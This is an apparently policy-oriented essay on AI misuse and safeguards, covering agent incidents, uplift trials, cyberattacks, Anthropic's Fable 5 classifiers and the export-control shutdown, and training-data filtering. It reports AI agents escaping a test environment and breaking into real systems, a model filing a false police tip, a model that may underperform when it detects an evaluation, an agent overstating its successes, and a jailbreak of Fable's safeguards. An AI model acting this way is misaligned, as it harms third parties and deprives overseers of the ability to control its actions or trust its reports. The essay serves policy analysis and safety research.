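Identity checks would not have prevented the break-ins, since OpenAI and Anthropic already know who their own researchers are. The checks would not have helped the gym's other customer either. Age checks might protect some children from unsuitable conversations, but they serve a different purpose from checks for known criminals.

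Anthropic found that the content filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth. Filters meant to stop criminals can therefore also stop an agent that nobody told to commit a crime, as long as the developer leaves them on. They would be much less likely to catch the false tip, because the same words would be harmless from a real witness. They can block a request for suicide methods, but may miss a delusion that develops over weeks of messages that each look innocent.

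Limits on autonomy would have helped in every case where a model acted on the outside world. Anthropic could have cut the internet connection, let Haiku read forms without submitting them, or required the gym assistant to ask before changing another customer's booking. OpenAI's isolated test environment was one such limit, but its agents escaped, so these limits also need monitoring and someone ready to stop the test. A cap on measured agency might have helped too, since the models' persistence contributed to both companies' incidents.

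A duty of care to users fits the lawsuits best, but it wouldn't cover Hugging Face, the police or the gym's other customer, because none of them was using the model that harmed them. Lawmakers could extend the duty to anyone a developer can foresee harming, which would matter most when there is no offender to prosecute. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", but The Record observed that the incident still raises questions about liability.

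A capability cap would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if it had come into force before OpenAI trained the models involved. It would have to be very strict to prevent the other incidents, because Anthropic's models got into real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Haiku 4.5 belongs to the company's smallest line of models. Supporters of a cap can accept that it would not prevent a false tip, because the incidents matter more to them as evidence about how future systems might behave.

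| Case | Identity check | Content filter | Limit on autonomy | Duty of care to users | Capability cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No | Probably, if left on | Yes, with monitoring | No | Yes, if early enough |
| Break-ins in Anthropic's tests | No | Yes, if left on | Yes | No | Only a strict one |
| False tip to the police | No | Unlikely | Yes | No | Only a very strict one |
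| Gym booking | No | Unlikely | Yes | Little | Unlikely |
| Alleged harm to chatbot users | Age checks only | Partly | Little | Yes | Unclear |

### When the developer is the user

The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Rules about who may use a model, or whether a developer may publish its weights, wouldn't have affected it. A law could severely restrict public use and still leave developers free to run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. Amodei's November proposals would narrow this gap, since they also cover training and internal use.

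Preparing for malicious users can itself be dangerous. Developers run cybersecurity tests on models with their safeguards turned off, partly to decide which safeguards a public model needs. A law that required more of these tests would lead to more models attempting hacking tasks without safeguards, so it should also set standards for containing those models.

Safeguards meant to stop criminals also hindered Hugging Face's defence. The company wanted to use commercial models to analyse records of the attack, but the providers' safeguards blocked it because the records contained real attack commands. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. Hugging Face says this isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it has shared its experience with the providers. They could verify the identity of security teams in advance and let them use the models for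 this kind of work.

Safeguards against accidents can be weak against criminals. A request for confirmation protects a user who never wanted to remove someone from a waiting list, but it won't stop a thief, who will confirm the action he wants.

### Privacy

Developers can monitor their own tests without reading anyone's private messages. After its July report, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from sources such as its security researchers' work, evaluations and training. When developers look for criminals among the public, the evidence is mixed in with medical questions, family arguments and business secrets.

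Suppose again that a thousand of a billion users want to kill on a large scale. If a monitoring system caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the others, it would flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 innocent ones. Human reviewers would then have to read the innocent people's conversations to tell the two groups apart.

The companies might also face pressure to pass what they find to the police. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* discusses experiments in which Anthropic's models tried to report apparent crimes to the authorities. It predicts that police and legislators will demand this ability once they know it exists, and notes that the United States has no national privacy law like the European Union's. The false tip in Philadelphia is another reason for caution, because a model that can invent a witness statement could also falsely accuse someone.

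Protecting vulnerable users also requires some monitoring, but it can be less intrusive than monitoring for malicious users. A chatbot that detects signs of suicidal thoughts can change how it responds and suggest a helpline without sending the conversation to anyone, while a company that detects a planned attack may have to tell someone else.

### Security, testing and incident reports

Protecting against misaligned AI and protecting against malicious users often require the same work. OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where a criminal could have found them just as easily. Removing them and fixing the flaws behind the break-in protects the company whether the next attacker is a person or an AI.

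Testing also serves both purposes if developers test how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never given its models a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. It has since built one. In a simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so their behaviour in the real world remains uncertain.

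Incident reporting also has wide support. METR wants companies to log cases where agents violate their developers' intentions and to investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder. OpenAI promised a framework for such disclosures after the wiki episode and filed a report with European regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). On the day of Anthropic's October report, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

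A duty to report should not depend on whether anyone meant harm, because the victim may not know whether anyone did. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it couldn't say which model had carried it out, and thought it could have been either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI said publicly five days later that the agents were its own.

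## How much AI adds to what a malicious person could already do

A model that explains how a toxin works might give a poisoner essential information he couldn't find elsewhere, or it might only save him a few hours of research. Restricting the model would prevent far more harm in the first case. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk with the model minus the risk if people had only other sources, such as search engines, textbooks and weaker models.

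Suppose N people attempt some attack each year. Each would succeed with probability p₀ using other means and p₁ with the model, and an average success does harm H. The model then adds expected harm of:

N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

Studies often report the ratio p₁/p₀ instead, which is hard to interpret without p₀. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds one success per million attempts, while raising a 10% chance to 12% adds 20,000. The formula also holds N fixed, although a helpful model might lead more people to try.

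The answer also depends on the baseline, because comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large total increase. If ten successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by 20%, every developer could truthfully report a modest effect, yet attackers would end up about six times as likely to succeed. California's law partly avoids this problem because its exclusion for public information doesn't treat what people can get from other foundation models as public.

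### From possible to likely

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the study of a possible misuse into three stages, which give the framework its name:

- Plausibility: can the system do this at all, even once?
- Performance: how well, cheaply and reliably does it do this, compared with other tools?
- Observed use: do people actually use it this way?

In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result impressed policymakers, but nobody had checked whether the students could have learned the same things from Google. The exercise therefore showed that this kind of misuse was plausible, but not how much risk the chatbots added.

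The evidence from each stage can be misleading. At the first stage, a tester who fails to get a dangerous answer may have asked badly. At the second, researchers have to study volunteers because they can't ethically equip real terrorists. At the third, they mostly see the attackers who were careless enough to get caught.

Experts can also predict the wrong misuse. In the 1980s, American analysts worried that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. Goldstein and Sastry recount that criminals instead used encryption to hide what they were doing.

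### What test scores can show

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting difficult experiments, a skill people normally learn through practice. The scores below come from *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, May 2026) and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which tested novices with and without AI.

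| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5% |
| Leading virologists | 22% |
| Novices with AI models | 28% |
| The latest models alone | 55% to 61% |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for frontier models, about 52%. The human scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person has to select all the true ones and no others. With five statements, a random guess would be right about 3% of the time, so the novices with only the internet did little better than guessing.

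Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a broader test, which gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve in writing or on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

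These are large effects on knowledge, but an attack also takes materials, equipment, manual skill and a way to avoid notice. Suppose an attack has five stages and a novice has a 30% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A model that made success certain at one stage would raise this to 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. That more than triples the chance of success, but the novice would still fail about 99% of the time. A high score is therefore weak evidence about whether an attack would succeed unless we also know how hard the other stages are.

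Scores are also becoming less useful. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test questions no longer reveal anything new about the models. Recent gains have been mostly on hard questions that, in theory, matter most for real dangers, so the trend is still some reason for concern.

### Trials with plans on paper

An uplift trial directly measures how much an AI model helps people do a task. Researchers divide volunteers at random, so that the groups should be about equally able. Everyone gets the same task and access to the internet, and one group also gets an AI model. Judges who don't know who had the model score the results, and the difference between the groups' scores is the estimated uplift.

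The first large trials, in 2024, found little evidence that AI helped. The research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear about 64% of the time if the models made no difference). OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. These results are now mainly of historical interest. RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023, and 15 teams were too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

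A much bigger trial followed in 2026. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 people with little relevant training. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Some planned an attack with an unreleased model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing how each one had been produced.

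The researchers counted uplift as material only if at least one score rose by a tenth of its scale or more, the rise was statistically significant, and both new and revised plans showed it. Only the radiological plans met all three conditions. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. After Amazon changed the model's training and filters, the model no longer met the threshold for radiological weapons in a repeat test.

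Experts rated the model's teaching as equal to an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases, yet the chemical plans didn't meet the standard for material uplift. Good answers may not help much if a determined person can find comparable ones elsewhere. But the standard was high, and a model could help some users without meeting it. Nobody carried out the plans, so the judges had to guess which ones would work.

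### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory but no teacher. The trial randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models of summer 2025, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

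Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval is wide enough that AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

The trial had too few successes to give a more precise estimate. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the success rate they saw, if AI had doubled the odds of finishing (from 6.6% to about 12%), the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

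There were signs of a smaller benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

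The effect of a 1.42-fold uplift depends on how likely attackers are to succeed without AI. If each of the thousand people in the earlier example who want to kill on a large scale has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in a given year, the uplift would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 0.1% to 0.14%. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would rise from about 63% to 76%. The trial didn't measure real attackers' chance of success, which also depends on obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

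Most experts were surprised by how little the AI group gained. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR (2026) that several people lowered their estimates of the risk as a result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought that novices with laboratory skills account for only part of the danger.

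This trial is the strongest support for letting ordinary users ask biology questions, at least of models like those from mid-2025. Even without safety filters, those models didn't turn many beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

A common explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people can't easily learn from text. Participants in both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, better models might not help beginners much more.

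Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause when they and other researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials, but many also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 used the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had treated all 56 as having the right plan, which put the success rate at 21% and made manual skill look like the obstacle.

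Some of these mistakes came from the models. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important errors. The null result is therefore less reassuring about current models, though nobody can say by how much without another trial. The 29 people may have been unusually able, so correct advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41%.

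*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by seven SecureBio scientists (Jia, Bostock, Mak et al., 2026), goes further, arguing that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience offers little protection. The low completion rates in both groups of Active Site's study are some evidence against this, although its tasks may have been harder than the simplest route an attacker could choose.

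### People who already have skills

The beginners who are easy to recruit for a trial may not be the most worrying attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes several kinds. A person working alone mainly gains information and help solving problems, and still has to do the physical work. An organised group can make better use of the same information by pooling skills and equipment. An insider at a laboratory may already have access that bypasses outside checks. States gain proportionally less because they start with so much, but a small improvement to a large weapons programme could still do more damage than a large improvement to an amateur's work.

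Developers' own trials suggest that AI does help experts. In Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview, plans by biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks with the model and 37% with only the internet. Even the best plans had flaws that would probably have stopped them from working.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's findings from a later exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 13 of 16 participants in one biology scenario thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which technical details mattered. These figures are also estimates and opinions, which are weaker evidence than a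 comparison with people who didn't have the model.

In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This supports putting safeguards on the strongest models. It doesn't contradict the Active Site result, because "basic technical background" covers people more skilled than most of that trial's volunteers, and the model is more than a year newer.

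### Attacks on computers

Researchers can test hacking more realistically than biology because a simulated network runs the same software as a real one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from around 10% in early 2024. In 2026 it found that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The simulation had no defenders, so the result is better evidence about poorly protected companies than about well-protected ones such as banks.

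Marginal risk is best judged against the tools and people an attacker could otherwise use. Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing a model with fuzzers, with a skilled person using such tools, and with a large team. Anthropic's figures mostly compare its models with one another. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. An unnamed security firm gave a more direct measure, reporting that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. An attacker with Mythos might therefore find some flaws that nobody else knew about, but so might a defender. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that abilities like these could cause serious damage without safeguards.

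Criminals and states have already used AI in cyberattacks. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same agent to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people made a handful of decisions in each campaign. The attackers' prompts had presented the work as legitimate security testing. The agent's reports to the attackers overstated its successes and sometimes listed passwords that didn't work.

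OpenAI drew a more reassuring conclusion in October 2025, having shut down more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024. It found that they mostly used AI to do familiar things faster and hadn't gained new kinds of attack. Amazon described a case in February 2026 that shows how much speed alone can matter. A Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. He relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and generally moved on when a target was well protected.

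None of these methods was new, but one unskilled person would have struggled to attack so many targets by hand. The marginal risk was therefore small only if we ignore the number of targets. In the formula, AI may multiply the number of attempts even if it barely changes the chance of breaking into any one network. This favours limits on what agents can do for unverified users, such as account checks and monitoring for attacks on many targets. It gives little support to restricting general security knowledge, which these attackers already had or could easily find.

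### What a quiet record can show

Supporters of openness often point out that AI has not yet caused the catastrophes people feared. For common crimes, the absence of observed harm is good evidence. Fraudsters make millions of attempts a day, so if AI helped them a lot, banks' losses should soon rise.

Years without harm are much weaker evidence about rare disasters than about common harms. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 5% a year under one theory and 1% under another. Four years without one would occur 81% of the time under the first theory and 96% of the time under the second. Someone who began by thinking the theories equally likely should now give the second a probability of only 54%. Even 54% is too high, because models improved so much over those four years that the first year is little evidence about the coming one.

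The record also has gaps. A company can search its own accounts for misuse, but nobody sees what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Some people who planned an attack with AI may have given up without ever appearing in the news. But a company that reports one shocking conversation may make the problem seem common. Goldstein and Sastry therefore want investigators to record who misused a system, for what and how often.

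### A trial that would settle more

The obvious next step would be to repeat Active Site's trial with current models. Righetti would like such trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, during which developers released four new frontier models. He thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, because most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is cheap.

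An otherwise identical repeat would also need roughly 400 people in each group, about five times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%. A smaller trial could be informative if the volunteers had some laboratory experience. If 40% of them could finish without AI, a trial with about 130 people per group would have the same chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. These volunteers would also be more like the attackers who might gain most, though they are harder to recruit than beginners.

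Such a trial should have three groups, all working with harmless materials: one with only the internet, one with the best open-weight model, and one with a frontier model whose safeguards are off. Comparing the first two groups would show how much a model that anyone can download already adds, and comparing the last two would show how much restricting the frontier model could still prevent. If the open-weight group did as well as the frontier group, keeping frontier models private would offer little protection against these attackers, and the money would be better spent on screening DNA orders.

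The researchers should measure planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from mistakes separately, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends, so that a failure at one stage doesn't hide progress at another. They would also need to check that the models performed as well as they could, because *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model that detects an uplift trial may underperform in it.

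Britain may be a good place for this work. It set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026 with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of the lab's aims is to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

Developers have to decide what to release before trial results are available. Righetti thinks a company can reasonably release a model before a full trial if it can tighten the safeguards afterwards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. That reasoning doesn't work for open weights, because the developer can't recall the copies. A developer should therefore want stronger evidence of low uplift before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model through a service it controls.

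## What restrictions aimed at malicious users cost everyone else

Restricting a model that would substantially help attackers can still do more harm than good if everyone else loses too much. The best-documented case is Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company deliberately blocked many harmless requests, and the US government still thought it should have blocked more.

### One model in two versions

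On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the vetted security partners in Project Glasswing.

The versions differed in their safeguards. Fable had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5.

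Fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved such a switch. A mistaken switch usually does less harm than a mistaken refusal, because the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one. Anthropic also started keeping business customers' data from these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. As a result, even customers whose requests it never blocked lost some privacy.

Another restriction was invisible to users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable gave weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were furious, and Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for this research while sabotaging other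 people's. The next day the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

A hidden limit may be harder for an attacker to probe, but it harms honest users more than a disclosed one. Without a notice telling them to try another tool, they may spend a week building on a deliberately bad answer.

### The shutdown

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

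National Law Review (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Businesses that had built Fable into their products had to find every tool that used it, including those that reached it through another company's software.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He made no such exception for Fable (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, though the government knew who would be using it.

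The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day after being unavailable for about 19 days. Assuming steady use, people lost as many Fable sessions as the original classifiers would have interrupted in more than a year (19 ÷ 0.05 = 380 days). They could still use Opus 4.8 in the meantime, so they lost the difference between the two models.

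### Three accounts of the danger

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick told Anthropic officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. David Sacks said that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as a minor risk and refused to fix it, and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds, citing one unnamed person, that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos.

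Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws in software. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent legal process. It warned that recalling models over findings like these would essentially stop new releases across the industry, because probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

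Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Nearly 150 eventually signed an open letter to the administration, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that the directive "has taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said any fix would make the model less useful for defence.

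Anthropic later tested its claim that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

This is good evidence that the jailbreak itself gave attackers very little. It doesn't address the worry about foreign intelligence services, since a service that obtained Mythos would have far more than the jailbreak revealed. But nationality was a poor test for that danger too. The order shut out Anthropic's own foreign engineers and didn't apply to American criminals, and a spy could lie about their nationality.

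### What should trigger a control

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards the government could have applied. It could control a model only if the model lets an adversary do materially more than it already can by other means. Or it could control any model with a sensitive capability, even if similar models are already widely available.

Anthropic's defence relied on the narrower standard. Hoefer thinks the broader one is more reasonable than its critics admit, because a government can't take a capability back after it has spread, and proof that a model offers something new may come too late. The broader standard is also easier to apply, since officials needn't know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that somebody could call sensitive, so this standard could burden honest users much more.

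Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much it lets a user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure. A scale like this could prevent another sudden shutdown if the government accepts it and companies don't score their own failures too leniently.

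The order's legal basis was also questionable. Export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technical information that move from one place or person to another, but most of Fable's users only sent it questions over the internet. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software wasn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

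Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. With policy this unpredictable, a hospital may reasonably hesitate to build a service on a model that could suddenly become unavailable.

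### The safety margin

Fable's classifiers blocked harmless requests partly by design. Anthropic wanted to block cybersecurity requests that were plainly harmful, such as one for a chain of exploits that would break into a system. It also wanted to block ambiguous ones, such as requests to find flaws in a program, which both attackers and defenders make. It knew that the classifiers would make mistakes near the boundary of what it wanted to block, so it also blocked many requests that were probably benign. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and Fable's was much larger than in any of Anthropic's earlier releases.

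The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a trick gets a request slightly past the classifier, the user may get only harmless help. Anthropic said the jailbreaks of Fable reported by the end of June were of this kind.

To get Fable back online, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. The company admits that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests were right, the classifier disrupts programmers' work to block something that several weaker models would do for anyone. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

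### When malicious requests are rare

When few users are malicious, even a very accurate filter will mostly block requests from innocent people. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 99 malicious requests and 9,999 benign ones, so only about 1% of the requests it blocks are malicious. For half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the filter would have to wrongly block only about 0.01% of benign requests, a hundredth of the original rate.

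A wider safety margin might raise the share of malicious requests caught to 99.9% and the share of benign requests blocked to 5%. On average, the filter would stop 0.9 more malicious requests and 39,996 more benign ones. The wider margin is worthwhile only if letting a malicious request through does more than about 44,000 times as much harm as blocking a benign one.

Whether the harm prevented outweighs the harm to legitimate users depends on the subject. One more fraudulent email probably isn't 44,000 times as bad as a programmer losing ten minutes, but useful help with a pandemic virus could be many millions of times as bad. The Misuse-Use Tradeoff therefore favours wide margins for a few subjects and narrow ones for most, even with the same classifier technology.

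Attackers can also try again. If each malicious request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But he would also set off about 99 blocks, and a developer that looked at the whole account could suspend him long before then. This is a good reason to keep records for a while. However, a professional who tests software for flaws all day would also set off many blocks, so her account might look much like the attacker's.

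### Who loses most

The restrictions affected less than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some users much more than others. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked, so biologists could hardly use it for their work, while an accountant might never have seen a notice.

Biology is hard to filter because the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A scientist developing a similar drug today might ask a model the same questions as someone who wants to poison people.

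In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable could then interpret a patient's blood test or help a student revise. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, so most of the original blocking hadn't been necessary in principle. It happened because Fable was released before a more precise classifier was ready. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. Biologists would have been using an older model either way, so the broad filter left them little worse off than a delay would have. This defence gets weaker the longer the remaining restrictions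 last.

In the autumn, Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* still told users to expect "high fallback rates" even on routine security tasks. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a document that the user didn't write can trigger a block. For some subjects, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before giving any answer, so an honest user blocked by mistake still pays. It does this to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and says that its filters produce the fewest false positives in those subjects.

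Vetting could remove much of this burden. If 90% of the 9,999 wrongly blocked requests in the example came from people who could prove their profession, exempting those people would cut the number to about 1,000 without loosening the filter for anyone else. Anthropic has verification programmes for security work and the life sciences. These probably suit someone at a large company better than a student or a volunteer who maintains free software at home, even though the volunteer's software may run on millions of computers. A vetted employee can also turn malicious, so exempt users would still need monitoring.

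### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can try to prevent the model from learning dangerous material, instead of checking every request. Removing the material after training has worked badly, because a little fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) often brings it back.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative of filtering the training text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and compared a model trained on unfiltered text with others trained on filtered text.

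Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of those common in papers on dual-use biology. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them, so the keyword list had evidently caught a lot of harmless science. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

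The researchers then tested the models with biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they also used a harder version in which a model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers found no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

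The filtered models also resisted tampering much better than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier methods had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtering remained effective after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

That attack took 17 hours on two specialised chips. It used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so the experiment mainly shows that filtering resists attacks that use little computing power. A state weapons programme could run a much longer one.

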